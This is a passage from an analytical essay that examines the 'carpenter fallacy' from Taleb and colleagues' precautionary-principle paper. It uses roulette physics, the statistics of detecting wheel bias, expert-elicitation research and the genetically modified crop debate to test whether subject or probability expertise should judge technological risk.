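# The carpenter fallacy: whether experts in probability or in the thing being modelled should judge technological risk

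## The carpenter and the probabilist: what the comparison claims

The carpenter fallacy is the supposed mistake of treating experts in how a technology is built as the authorities on how dangerous it is. Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues introduced the term in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), while arguing for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Taleb, who writes on extreme events and worked at New York University's engineering school, wrote the paper with a philosopher (Read), a mathematician (Raphael Douady) and two researchers on complex systems (Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam).

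"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" reports that risk managers who doubt that biologists understand the dangers of genetically modified crops are sometimes asked, "are you a biologist?" The paper replies that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter, although building the wheel takes carpentry. To understand how a gambler goes broke, "we know to ask a probabilist, not a carpenter". The paper concludes that detailed knowledge of biological processes is likewise no substitute for rigor about probability.

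The issue applies to much more than crops. Governments and companies regularly decide whose estimate of a danger to act on, and they usually start by asking the people who build or study the technology.

### What the probabilist knows

The roulette half of the comparison refers to a classical problem, the gambler's ruin. Suppose a gambler has 50 chips and bets one chip on red at every spin until he has either 100 chips or none. A European wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so he wins each bet with probability 18/37, or 48.6%, which is close to even. If *r* is the ratio of the chance of losing to the chance of winning, here 19/18, then his chance of doubling his money is 1/(*r*⁵⁰ + 1), or about 6%, and his chance of going broke is about 94%. If he instead bet all 50 chips on red in a single spin, his chance of doubling them would be 48.6%. The comparison is right on this point, because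 a carpenter's training would not reveal that difference.

Taleb and colleagues use "ruin" for any loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler's bankruptcy or a species' extinction. They are concerned with ruin on the largest scale, such as the end of humanity or of life on the planet. They argue that small risks of this kind are deceptive because people take them one at a time, and each new one looks reasonable on its own.

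The arithmetic is short. Let every exposure carry the same chance *p* of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which approaches 1 as *n* grows, for any *p* above zero.

| Chance of ruin per exposure | Chance of ruin within 10,000 exposures | Exposures needed for an even chance of ruin |
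|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | about 693,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | about 693 million |

Taleb and colleagues infer from this that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". The table gives a reason to be cautious about that inference. Over 10,000 exposures, a *p* of one in ten thousand means probable ruin, while a *p* of one in a billion means a risk that most people would ignore. The limit also depends on *p* staying constant. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, starting from 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin over an endless series would stay below 2 in 10,000. Whether and how fast risk falls with use depends on the technology.

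### Fat tails and the precautionary principle

Probabilists also know something about how harm adds up. Body weight has a thin tail, meaning that extreme values are so rare that no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has a fat tail, meaning that one extreme case can outweigh all the ordinary ones together. *The Precautionary Principle* notes that a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined.

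The paper draws the formal boundary at a class of distributions known as subexponential. Take two independent draws, *X*₁ and *X*₂, from the same distribution. For this class, as the threshold *x* grows,

P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X*₁ > *x*) → 2

The chance that the sum of two draws passes a very high threshold is about twice the chance that one given draw passes it alone, so a huge total almost always comes from one huge draw. If two strangers own two billion dollars between them, probably one is very rich and the other isn't, whereas two strangers who together weigh 260 kilograms are probably both heavy.

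A long quiet record may therefore lack the one event that would have dominated it. Taleb and colleagues give the financial crash of 2008 as their example. Economic data from the 1980s onward looked stable while financial firms grew more dependent on one another, and a shock that might once have stayed local spread through the whole system. Their general explanation for fat tails is interdependence, because shocks that set off other shocks don't average out as independent local shocks tend to.

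The precautionary principle is their rule for such situations. In its general form, it requires those who propose an action with a suspected grave risk to show that the action is safe. An older and influential wording, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, held that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the London School of Economics, points out that this wording seems to apply to everything, since science never supplies full certainty. The 2014 version is narrower. It demands near-certainty of safety only where harm could be permanent and spread through an entire system, and leaves all other cases to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. The 2014 paper applies the rule to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents it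 treats as local.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was broadly sympathetic but disliked the talk of "burden of proof", which reminded him of a bet with only one side. He thought it sensible to treat risks that strike everyone at once differently from risks that strike people separately, such as car crashes.

### The case against the specialists

The argument so far shows that probabilists know something useful. Taleb and colleagues also argue that specialists judge risk poorly in their own fields, and they offer two kinds of support for this claim.

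One argument is that geneticists' training is too limited for them to judge the risk. According to the paper, they do not know the developmental, physiological, medical, cognitive and environmental consequences of changing an organism's genes, and most of these subjects lie outside their competence. They are also not trained to recognise how gaps in knowledge affect risk, whereas even bridge builders, who rely on far better established science, plan explicitly for failure. This is a fair point about any single discipline, but it is also an argument for asking physiologists and ecologists as well as geneticists, all of whom are experts in the thing being modelled.

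The paper's other support for the comparison is the record of grave errors by specialists. It names thalidomide, the diet drug fen-phen, Tylenol and the painkiller Vioxx as recalls that show "blindness on the part of the specialist". An appendix lists 18 drugs, treatments and habits with their unintended harms, including birth defects from thalidomide, heart attacks from Vioxx, and tumors in the daughters of women who took the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy.

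The list has weaknesses, though, as evidence about who should judge risk. It contains only failures, so it can't show how often doctors are wrong, and it includes no judgements by probabilists to compare with theirs. Tylenol is a poor fit because the appendix lists it for liver damage, but its best-known recall, in 1982, followed the deliberate poisoning of capsules with cyanide. The appendix also cites medical research for almost every entry, and the harms that people with medical knowledge missed were found by people who knew both medicine and statistics. Cardiologists, for example, ran the controlled trial which showed that encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeat, increased deaths.

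The paper's best evidence comes from neuroscience. In 2011 Sander Nieuwenhuis, Birte Forstmann and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published a review of 513 articles from five leading journals. Of the articles that compared the sizes of two experimental effects, 78 did so correctly and 79 did not.

Suppose a drug raises a score by 20 points in one group and by 12 in another, each with a standard error of 9. The first result is statistically significant (p-value about 0.03) and the second is not (about 0.18). It is an easy error to infer from this that the drug works better in the first group. A correct analysis tests the difference between the groups, which is 8 points with a standard error of 12.7. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p-value about 0.53).

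These capable scientists knew their field but mishandled chance about half the time. The count concerns the analysis of experiments and provides little direct evidence about rare catastrophes. It does show that people can know a subject well without being competent in statistics. However, the three reviewers themselves worked in psychology and cognitive neuroscience.

### Where the probability comes from

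The formula for repeated exposure turns *p* into a forecast, but *p* has to be found some other way. For roulette, one counts the pockets and assumes that each is equally likely, which is only approximately true of real wheels. A new crop or a new reactor has no comparable set of equally likely outcomes to count.

In the standard approach to risk assessment, subject knowledge enters before any calculation starts. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* defines risk as a function of the probability of a harmful effect and its severity, and it makes identifying the hazard, or what could go wrong, the prerequisite of any assessment. Assessors then look for experiments and databases, and where these fall short they ask people who know the subject.

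Taleb and colleagues reply that where ruin is possible, the size of *p* does not matter, and one need only show that *p* is not zero. They measure harm as destruction added up over time, so destruction that lasts forever is infinite harm. Infinite harm multiplied by any *p* above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Even if the best estimate of *p* is zero, some uncertainty about that estimate gives the same result. They describe this as using "probability theory without computing probabilities". In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) applied the approach to global warming, asking what the right policy would be if no reliable climate models existed.

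The reply is ingenious, but without some limit it would count against almost any choice, because almost any action has some conceivable path to catastrophe, and so does refusing to act. Some of Gelman's readers likened the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a slight chance that God exists decisive. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues reject that comparison on their project page for *The Precautionary Principle*. Another reader doubted that the benefits of genetically modified crops had to be finite if the harms did not.

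The authors do limit their argument. They dismiss the worry that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth, because nature has survived trillions of small disturbances and the chance of ruin from one more is "practically" zero. This is sensible, but it is a judgement about the size of *p*, and it depends on a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. Someone therefore has to decide whether a modified crop belongs with the trillions of harmless disturbances.

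Taleb and colleagues argue that engineered genes have not passed through long natural selection, and that modified plants can cross with wild ones and spread beyond recall. These are claims about biology, whether or not they are correct. They would answer that one can tell whether harm could spread through a system by studying its connections, without knowing which part will fail or how. This is often true of banks that owe one another money, but crops are connected through pollen, seed and food supply, and one has to know how these behave. Taleb's later *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* in effect allows for this, since he accepts as a rational objection any demonstration that a particular domain has thin tails or no systemic effects. It is hard to see how a critic could demonstrate either without knowing the domain.

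### Two kinds of expertise

Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, had separated these abilities long before 2014. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy introduced the terms in 1968, when they proposed "normative" and "substantive" standards for a good probability assessment. Heinrich (1971), in *Expert Opinion About Uncertainty*, explains them with a weather forecast. One person gives a 20% chance of rain tomorrow, another gives 90%, and it rains. The second did better by the substantive standard, which compares assessments with reality. Both did well by the normative standard, provided that each number matched what that person really believed. One day is weak evidence, so a fair test of the substantive standard needs many forecasts, to see whether it rains on about 90% of the days given a 90% chance. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is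 called calibration.

Winkler and Murphy used the adjectives to grade assessments, but later writers used them to classify people. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010), for instance, distinguishes subject-matter experts, normative experts and generalists. One person can have both subject expertise, which is knowledge of how the thing works or is built, and normative (or probability) expertise, which is skill in reasoning with chances and stating uncertainty as numbers.

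Research on judgement suggests that neither knowledge of the subject nor knowledge of probability is enough alone. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, attribute bad probabilities to ignorance of the subject, of the laws of probability, or of both, as well as to lack of feedback and badly put questions. They cite a study in which blackjack dealers, who watch thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated than lay people about how often particular hands occur. In another study they cite, physicians confused the chance of cancer given a positive test with related probabilities. Across nine studies that compared experts with the public, Wright and colleagues found little evidence that the experts judged risks more accurately. These findings favor Taleb's side. But they also report two studies in which people whose probabilities obeyed the mathematical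 laws more closely were no better calibrated, so consistent probabilities can still be wrong. American weather forecasters, the outstanding success in the review, know the weather, have practice in stating probabilities, and soon find out whether it rained.

### A weak and a strong reading

The carpenter passage can be read as claiming either that subject expertise is not enough to judge a risk or, more strongly, that it is not needed. Much of the disagreement over the passage comes from confusing these two claims.

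The sentences about substitution support the weak reading most clearly. No amount of skill in carpentry "can replace rigor" about long runs of bets, and neither can any amount of biological detail. Someone who writes this may still want a biologist to help judge the risk. The remarks on geneticists' training and the neuroscience count also fit the weak reading, since they show that specialists lack something, not that what they know is useless.

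The strong reading comes from the image itself, in which we go to the probabilist and "not" to the carpenter, and nobody asks whether the probabilist is a carpenter. The authors went further in a reply to a biologist, writing that discussions of carpentry "are not relevant to and distract from identifying the risks associated with gambling". By the comparison, biology is a distraction too. Gelman enjoyed the line and quoted it, but said he felt "unmoored" in the dispute and did not take it as proof that Taleb was right. One of his readers objected that a wheel's construction is irrelevant only when the wheel is ideal. Another defended the authors, saying that their method allows for subject knowledge in deciding whether the precautionary rule applies at all, which is the weak reading.

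The weak claim needs only examples of people who knew a technology well but misjudged its risk because they lacked skill with probability. The strong claim needs examples of people who did not know the technology but still judged its risk at least as well as those who did. The eight cases that follow, beginning with real roulette wheels, test both claims.

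## Roulette wheels: when the construction affects the odds

The probabilist in the comparison can work out a gambler's prospects without knowing how anyone built the wheel, but his answer depends heavily on the probability of winning each bet. A gambler who starts with 50 chips and wins each bet with probability 18/37 has a 94% chance of going broke before doubling his money. If one more pocket won, the probability would be 19/37 and his chance of going broke would be 6%. So it matters where the figure of 18/37 comes from and whether it is accurate for real wheels.

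### Why red comes up about half the time

The traditional reason for giving every pocket the same chance is that nobody has grounds to expect one more than another. Mazliak (2012) explains in *Poincaré's Odds* that this did not satisfy the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, because it derives probabilities from cases already assumed to be equally probable. In the 1890s Poincaré looked instead for an argument from the motion of the wheel. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries had found the same idea about ten years earlier, but Poincaré apparently did not know of it. Mathematicians now call this approach the method of arbitrary functions.

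The simplest version has no ball. Someone spins a wheel with *N* equal arcs, alternately red and black, and it stops with one arc opposite a fixed pointer. Let *x* be the stopping position as a fraction of a full turn, and let a curve *f*(*x*) describe how likely each position is. Nobody knows *f*, which depends on the push and the friction. It is the "arbitrary function" that gives the method its name. Poincaré assumed only that the curve is smooth, so that its slope never exceeds some number *M*.

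Now compare a red arc with the black arc beside it. Each is 1/*N* wide, so between matching points on the two arcs the height of the curve changes by at most *M*/*N*. The chance of stopping on the red arc therefore differs from the chance of stopping on the black one by at most *M*/*N*². The wheel has *N*/2 such pairs, and over the whole wheel

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ *M*/(2*N*)

which approaches zero as *N* grows, whatever the curve looks like.

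If a wheel with 36 arcs stops in one half three times as often as in the other, and *f* rises steadily to a peak and falls steadily back to zero, the steepest slope is 4. The formula then limits the gap between the chances of red and black to 1/18, so red's chance lies between 47.2% and 52.8% despite the wheel's strong bias towards one half.

Spinning a roulette wheel faster has a similar effect to adding arcs. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, the angle it turns through grows with the square of its starting speed. Doubling the speed therefore halves the range of speeds that end on any one arc, so a smooth spread of speeds covers many red and black arcs in turn. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) describes a theorem by the mathematician Eberhard Hopf that makes this exact. With the number of arcs fixed, the stopping position approaches a uniform distribution as speeds increase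 without limit, even if the wheel is unbalanced and friction varies with its position.

The result is impressive because it needs so little information, but it does assume a smooth curve, and Mazliak notes that Poincaré gave no real justification for this. Butterfield adds that for any fixed number of arcs, some curve is jagged enough to make red almost certain. If a wheel had only two arcs and turned at most once, even an unskilled croupier could choose the color.

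The arcs must also be equal, which depends on whoever machines the wheel. Casino roulette adds a ball that drops from a rim, so it matters whether the wheel is level. The players must not know how fast a given spin is going, which depends on what they can observe before betting closes. Probability theory alone cannot establish that a given table meets these conditions. Regulators write some of them into specifications for the wheel. The New Zealand Gazette's *Casino Table Games Rules* require 37 equally spaced compartments, with the numbered ones alternately red and black, on a wheel that is level and moves "freely and evenly".

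### Predicting where the ball will fall

Casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the croupier has launched the ball, so a player can watch the spin before betting. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012), the mathematician Michael Small and the electronic engineer Chi Kong Tse tested how much this helps the player, using a 32-inch European wheel of the kind that casinos buy.

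Their model follows the ball for as long as its path is simple. While it circles in the outer rim, friction slows it at a nearly constant rate. It stays there until its angular speed *ω* falls to the point where

*ω*² = (*g*/*r*) tan *α*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *r* is the ball's distance from the center, and *α* is the slope of the fixed bowl around the wheel. After leaving the rim, the ball spirals inward, strikes a metal deflector and drops onto the spinning wheel. On a level table it leaves the rim at the same speed every time, so the descent always takes about the same time and only the time in the rim varies. Anyone who measures the speed and deceleration of the ball and the wheel can calculate when the ball will reach the deflectors and which pocket will be underneath. Small and Tse treated the bouncing after that as random.

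Small and Tse began with hand timing, recording each moment the ball or the wheel passed a fixed point. In 22 spins they predicted the correct half of the wheel 13 times. A winning bet spread over 18 pockets returns twice the stake, so the expected return at that rate is 2 × 13/22 − 1, or +18%, compared with −2.7% for a random bet. In the paper's summary they call this "at least 18%", which is more than 22 spins can support. They report a p-value below 0.15, but by direct calculation, someone guessing blindly would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time.

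A second experiment is better evidence. A camera above the wheel took about 90 pictures a second through 700 spins, and software made the predictions. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, outside the 99% confidence interval. It landed unusually seldom in a pocket about a quarter of a turn before the predicted one, which it could have reached only by bouncing backward. Results for 30 of the 37 pockets were within the 90% interval, so most of the wheel looked random. One or two odd results among 37 pockets would ordinarily mean little, but the result for the target pocket carries more weight because that pocket was specified in advance. The experiments are fairly good evidence that prediction can beat chance on a level wheel, but much weaker evidence of the size of the advantage. Small and Tse thought the margin for profit was slim and that casinos could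 reduce it with minor adjustments.

Prediction is much easier when the table tilts. The speed at which the ball leaves the rim then varies around the circumference, and the ball tends to leave from one stretch that covers well under half of it. The player mainly has to work out where the wheel will be when the ball leaves. Small and Tse derived this from their model and ran their camera trials only on a level wheel. A tilt of 0.2 degrees is enough, and it raises one side of a 32-inch wheel about 3 millimeters above the other. Small and Tse cite a 1969 paper in which the American mathematician Edward Thorp reported that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied tilted at least that much.

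A tilt of this kind does not necessarily make any number come up more often than the others, because the numbers are on the rotating part, which is in a different position each time the ball falls. A casino could record many thousands of results from such a wheel and find nothing wrong, even while a player with a stopwatch was making money from it.

### Jagger, Thorp and Shannon

Some roulette wheels favor particular numbers. The most famous story about them concerns Joseph Jagger, a Yorkshire textile worker. Papers Past's *Broke The Bank At Monte Carlo*, a 1939 newspaper article, calls him a mechanic who knew from his trade that nobody could build a wheel with perfectly equal slots. His workmates wrote down the winning numbers day after day, then bet on the ones that had come up most. If this is true, Jagger was closer to the carpenter than to the probabilist, though his method also depended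 on a lot of counting.

Accounts of Jagger's win differ. Small and Tse repeat a version in which he won £65,000 in 1873 with six hired assistants. Calderdale Council dates the first bet to July 7, 1875. O'Hare writes in *The man who reinvented the wheel* that Jagger traveled with a son and a nephew in 1880 and won 2 million francs.

Little documentary evidence supports the story. Fletcher (2021), a historian and Jagger's great-great-great-niece, recalls in *The true story of the man who broke the Monte Carlo bank* that her search of newspapers turned up only an article her father had written in 1960. The 1939 article is earlier, but it still appeared decades after the event. Jagger also left an estate of just £2,081. However, O'Hare reports that Fletcher found his journey in the records of the travel company Thomas Cook and his property purchases in council archives. Robin Quinn, who had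 written that Jagger was probably an invention, changed his mind after reading her book. Jagger therefore probably went to Monte Carlo and came home with money, but the travel and property records don't show how he won it.

Thorp's work on prediction is much better documented, mostly by himself. In *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (1998), he describes how he began in 1955 as a physics student. He knew of a theorem that no mathematical betting system could beat roulette, but he believed that casinos kept their wheels in good mechanical order, so the ball's path might be as predictable as a planet's. A cheap half-size wheel proved too irregular for prediction, but the casino wheels he later inspected ran smoothly.

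In 1960 Edward Thorp began working with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They bought a regulation roulette wheel for $1,500 and trained with a clock and a strobe light, which cut their typical timing error from 0.03 seconds to 0.01. Their computer had twelve transistors and was the size of a cigarette pack. One of them timed the ball and the wheel with switches under his toes, and the other heard a musical tone that indicated which eighth of the wheel to bet on.

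Thorp calculated that he and Shannon needed a prediction error with a standard deviation of 16 pockets or less to make a profit. They achieved about 10, which gave an expected gain of 44% on the best single number. Shannon also pointed him to a 1956 formula by John Kelly for choosing the size of bets. It maximizes the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth and so avoids stakes large enough to ruin him. Even with the odds in their favor, they needed a probabilist's knowledge to decide how much to bet.

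The two men and their wives tried the device in Las Vegas in the summer of 1961 with ten-cent chips. The wires to the earpiece kept breaking, and they never played for serious money, although the laboratory figure has sometimes been retold as a story of casino riches. Thorp writes that the results matched those in the laboratory, but he gives no tally of bets. Nevada banned such machines in 1985.

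A later case shows how easily legends form. In 2004 three players won £1.3 million at the Ritz casino in London, and Small and Tse repeat press reports that the players used a laser scanner. NextDraft's *The Spin Doctor* quotes a Bloomberg reporter who spent six months on the case and concluded that "there was no laser". Benzinga's *The Secrets of a Roulette Predictor* reports that one of the players, who went by Niko Tosa, says he used no computer and that the wheel was old and predictable.

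The theorem that had discouraged betting systems still held, but these players found bets that its assumptions did not cover, and they could do so only because they had studied the machine. Thorp (1984), in *The Mathematics of Gambling*, points out that the claim that nobody can beat roulette assumes a mechanically perfect wheel, yet the more perfect the wheel, the better the laws of physics predict it. Casinos could prevent players from using such predictions by closing the betting before the ball is launched, though in Thorp's experience they rarely did.

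### What inspectors check, and what counting can find

American regulators rely first on physical inspection. The Maryland Lottery and Gaming Control Agency's *Roulette Standard Rules Version 1.4* (2022) require a floor supervisor or a member of the security department to examine the equipment before a table opens. That person passes the ball over a magnet or compass, looks for hidden devices, and checks that the wheel is level, turns freely and has no loose parts. Indiana's *68 Ind. Admin. Code 14-7-4* requires the pit boss to make a similar inspection, using a level, and the casino to keep a daily log. Ohio also requires statistical checks. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Table games inspection and maintenance* requires procedures for inspecting and balancing wheels and for "assessing the randomness of game outcomes".

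A casino would not want to depend on results alone, because a defect in the wheel can give players an advantage. Suppose a loose divider makes one pocket win 1 time in 33 instead of 1 in 37. A winning bet on a single number returns 36 times the stake, so the player's expected return on that pocket is 36/33 − 1, or +9.1%.

The fault is valuable but hard to see in the results. The pocket's chance has risen from 2.70% to 3.03%, a difference of 0.33 percentage points. On a fair wheel, the share of wins in *n* spins has a standard deviation of about 0.162/√*n*. For the extra wins to amount to three standard deviations,

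*n* = (3 × 0.1622 / 0.003276)² ≈ 22,050

After that many spins, a fair pocket would on average have come up about 596 times and this one about 668. Even then, the chance of noticing the fault is only about 50%, because half the time the faulty pocket will have come up fewer than 668 times.

That calculation also applies only if someone already suspects this pocket. An investigator who tests all 37 pockets has 37 chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm as low as before, he has to require about four standard deviations instead of three, which takes about 38,500 spins.

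Real data show how hard it is to detect a bias. Salirrosas Martínez (2016), in *Biased roulette wheel*, recorded 10,980 spins of a physical wheel at an online casino in Riga over 23 days. At that pace, 22,050 spins would take about 46 days and 38,500 would take 81. In his first 5,000 spins, the number 9 won 161 times, or 1 time in 31. That looks worse than the fault in the example, but it is only 2.3 standard deviations above expectation, and at least one of the 37 numbers would win that often in more than a third of 5,000-spin samples from a fair wheel. The wheel as a whole passed a standard test for bias.

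The number 9 then kept winning. After 7,479 spins it had come up 245 times, just over three standard deviations above expectation. A gambler who looked only at the number 9 might have declared the wheel faulty. By 10,095 spins the excess had fallen to 2.2 standard deviations, and it was still unclear whether anything was wrong with the pocket.

The records can also be faulty. Small and Tse report that the statistician Karl Pearson found large biases in a set of roulette results, apparently because the journalists he had hired to collect them were lazy. He could not tell from probability theory alone whether the wheel or the records were at fault.

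Someone who opens the wheel and tests the dividers may find a loose one in minutes. The inspector may also overlook a fault, and working out how far a loose divider has shifted the odds still requires counting results or modelling the bounce. But if inspection shows which pocket to watch, the count can need over 16,000 fewer spins, as in the example. A spirit level can also detect a tilt that does not change the frequencies.

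This is poor support for the strong reading of the carpenter passage, which says the construction can be left out. The weak reading is easy to defend, because Jagger's supposed insight about machinery would have been useless without weeks of tallying, and Thorp and Shannon needed statistics at every stage, from analysing timing errors to choosing the size of their bets.

### The ludic fallacy

Taleb had himself warned against using casinos as a model of risk. In *The Black Swan* (2007), his book on rare events, he uses the term "ludic fallacy", from the Latin for game, for the mistake of treating uncertainty in life like the chances in games, where the rules and odds are known. One of his examples is a casino that had worked hard to control its gambling risks. The casino's largest losses came from events that no model of gambling included, such as a tiger's attack on a star performer and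 an employee's failure to send tax forms to the government.

In the same chapter, Taleb asks two invented characters to assume that a coin is fair. It has come up heads 99 times in a row. What is the chance of tails on the next toss? Dr John, an engineer who works as an actuary, answers one half, because the coin is fair by assumption and each toss is independent. Taleb sides with Fat Tony, a streetwise dealmaker from Brooklyn, who answers no more than 1% because the coin must be loaded.

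Probability theory also supports the conclusion that the coin is rigged, once we allow for doubt that it is fair. A fair coin gives 99 heads in a row about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. After seeing such a run, even someone who initially put the chance of a two-headed coin at one in a billion should be practically certain of it. Dr John's arithmetic is correct, but he never questions the claim that the coin is fair.

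The carpenter passage seems to recommend consulting someone who calculates the odds from an ideal wheel, and it treats how the wheel was made as irrelevant. It also makes the odd choice of using a casino game to explain the danger of a new crop.

There is a good defense of the way *The Precautionary Principle* uses roulette. *The Black Swan* objects to taking known odds from games and applying them where nobody knows the odds. *The Precautionary Principle* uses roulette to show that repeated exposure can end in ruin, then argues about crops without borrowing the game's odds or putting a number on the risk. Fat Tony is not a carpenter either, since he knows nothing about minting coins. He becomes suspicious because of the results and because he knows how people cheat. On this view, the book and the paper both criticize experts who trust their models too far, actuaries in the book and geneticists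 in the paper.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, I would think, for most readers of both works.

It gives less support to the comparison itself, because whether repeated bets end in ruin depends on who has the edge. A gambler with 50 chips who never stops playing is certain to go broke if he wins each bet with probability 18/37, but has a 93% chance of never going broke if that probability is 19/37. At a real table, the condition of the wheel and what the player can see of it may determine which of these odds he has.

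Tony's method works when the results are wildly out of line, as 99 heads are, but he could watch a roulette wheel for months without noticing that one pocket wins 1 time in 33. If a technology's first serious failure would be irreversible, there will be no run of bad results to make him suspicious, so someone will have to examine the technology itself before it is used.

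## Genetically modified crops: the dispute the comparison was made for

A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Most on the market tolerate a weedkiller or kill certain insects by making a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Farmers planted 4.2 million acres of such crops in 1996 and about 450 million in 2014, according to *GMO Alarmist Nassim Taleb Backs Out of Debate. I Refute Him Anyway*, a critique of Taleb's position in Reason magazine.

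Taleb and his co-authors wrote the carpenter passage about genetically modified crops. They fear that the first serious failure of these crops could be irreversible. Someone has to establish beforehand whether such a failure is possible, and the two sides disagree about whether that requires a biologist.

### Why crops and not reactors

*The Precautionary Principle* applies its rule only to harms that are both fat-tailed and systemic. It exempts small-scale nuclear power partly because scientists have studied its dangers in detail, but the exemption would need reconsidering if nuclear power grew so large that the harm might no longer be local.

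Their case for including modified crops starts with uncontrolled spread. Modified plants can cross with wild ones, and nobody can then separate the two. The scale of planting adds to the danger. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans. Processed foods contain corn as syrup, oil and starch, so a hidden fault would reach most of the population. Farmers also grow these crops as monocultures, with a single crop covering a large area.

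The rest of the case concerns selection. A traditional breeder changes plants gradually, and a harmful variant tends to die out in one place before many people depend on it. Genetic engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato without this gradual selection. The authors compare this with diseases that jump from animals to people. A pathogen often becomes milder as it evolves with its host, because killing the host stops it from spreading, but it can be deadly to a species it has not infected before.

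| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Repeated exposure to a constant chance of ruin makes ruin almost certain | Mathematical |
| Where failures cause further failures, the total harm can have a fat tail | Mathematical, given a rule for how failures spread |
| Modified plants and their genes spread beyond recall | Biological |
| A few modified crops cover much of the farmland and enter most diets | Agricultural |
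| Slow selection removes harmful variants before they spread widely | Biological |
| Targeted changes avoid that filter and have larger unknown effects | Biological |
| The resulting harm could be global and permanent | Biological |

The mathematical premises are sound, but they apply equally to banks, epidemics and anything else in which harm spreads from one part to the next. Only the argument's non-mathematical premises connect them to crops.

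The paper's treatment of nuclear power also depends on subject expertise. Physicists and engineers had to study reactors before anyone could say that an accident stays local. The paper similarly exempts antibiotics as long as the scale of use stays local. Yet genes for antibiotic resistance pass between bacteria and travel with patients, and it takes a microbiologist to judge how far they spread.

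### The exchange with Trevor Charles

In November 2014 the microbiologist Trevor Charles published a review of the paper with eleven comments, many of them requests for a mechanism, a definition or a citation. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) objected that many of these requests were examples of the carpenter fallacy, because arguments from probability "do not require biological citations". They also supplied several biological citations, including a report on modified plants growing wild around the world, a Canadian study of pesticides in mothers' blood, and research on weeds that have evolved resistance to weedkiller.

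Charles asked which techniques counted as genetic modification. Taleb and colleagues answered that they meant changing an organism's genes "in a targeted way" for an intended effect, whereas a breeder changes genes indirectly by selecting plants with good traits. They supported the distinction with a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods*, which ranked twelve methods by how likely they were to have unintended effects. They give the order below, from least to most likely. In that list, *Agrobacterium* is a bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants, and a gene gun fires particles coated with DNA into plant cells.

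| Rank | Method | Genetic engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection from a uniform population | No |
| 2 | Selection from a varied population | No |
| 3 | Crossing approved varieties | No |
| 4 | *Agrobacterium*, DNA from a close relative | Yes |
| 5 | Crossing closely related species by pollen | No |
| 6 | Crossing distantly related species by pollen | No |
| 7 | Fusing cells from different plants | No |
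| 8 | Using variation that arises in cell culture | No |
| 9 | Gene gun, DNA from a close relative | Yes |
| 10 | *Agrobacterium*, DNA from a distant relative | Yes |
| 11 | Gene gun, DNA from a distant relative | Yes |
| 12 | Mutation by radiation or chemicals | No |

The authors correctly point out that three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering, but the ranking is awkward for their definition. *Agrobacterium* comes fourth or tenth depending on where the DNA is from, and in fourth place it ranks below ordinary crosses between species. The riskiest method is mutation breeding, in which breeders damage a plant's DNA at random and keep any useful results. Reason reports that an official database lists more than 3,200 varieties produced this way, over 1,000 of them staple crops.

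The authors replied that mutation breeding mostly changes single letters of DNA, which also happens in nature, and that a badly damaged plant usually fails before it can do harm. An engineer, by contrast, can keep a plant healthy while introducing changes with unforeseen effects, they argued. They also doubted that the Academy's ranking would hold for effects on whole organisms and ecosystems. These arguments may be good, but they are about how plants work, so a probabilist would have to ask a plant scientist whether they are true.

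Charles also wrote that nobody had reported adverse health effects from the process of genetic modification. The authors replied with possible effects they thought worth testing, such as more weedkiller in food, harm from the Bt protein, and cancer from disturbed gene regulation. They added that their principle does not require evidence of harm. A reader of Gelman's blog noticed that this part of the reply had little to do with ruin. More pesticide in food could make many people ill, but it is hard to see how it would end humanity.

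On other points the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Charles objected that farmers also grow unmodified crops in monoculture. The authors agreed that monoculture and genetic modification were separate sources of risk, but said that the combination was worse than either alone and favored replacing monoculture too.

### Connections that carry harm

Charles first asked how scientific analysis can distinguish a global risk from a local one, and by what mechanism a modified crop might do global harm. Taleb and colleagues answered with examples from three other systems. Bankruptcies cause further bankruptcies, an overloaded power station overloads the next, and infected people infect others. The mechanisms differ, but in each case harm spreads through connected parts unless a boundary stops it. They concluded that the connections alone reveal the potential for global harm, and that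 trade and modified crops are removing the boundaries between distant ecosystems.

This works well enough for banks that owe one another money, but connections matter only if they can transmit the harm in question. Air travel, for example, can spread influenza between cities but not injuries.

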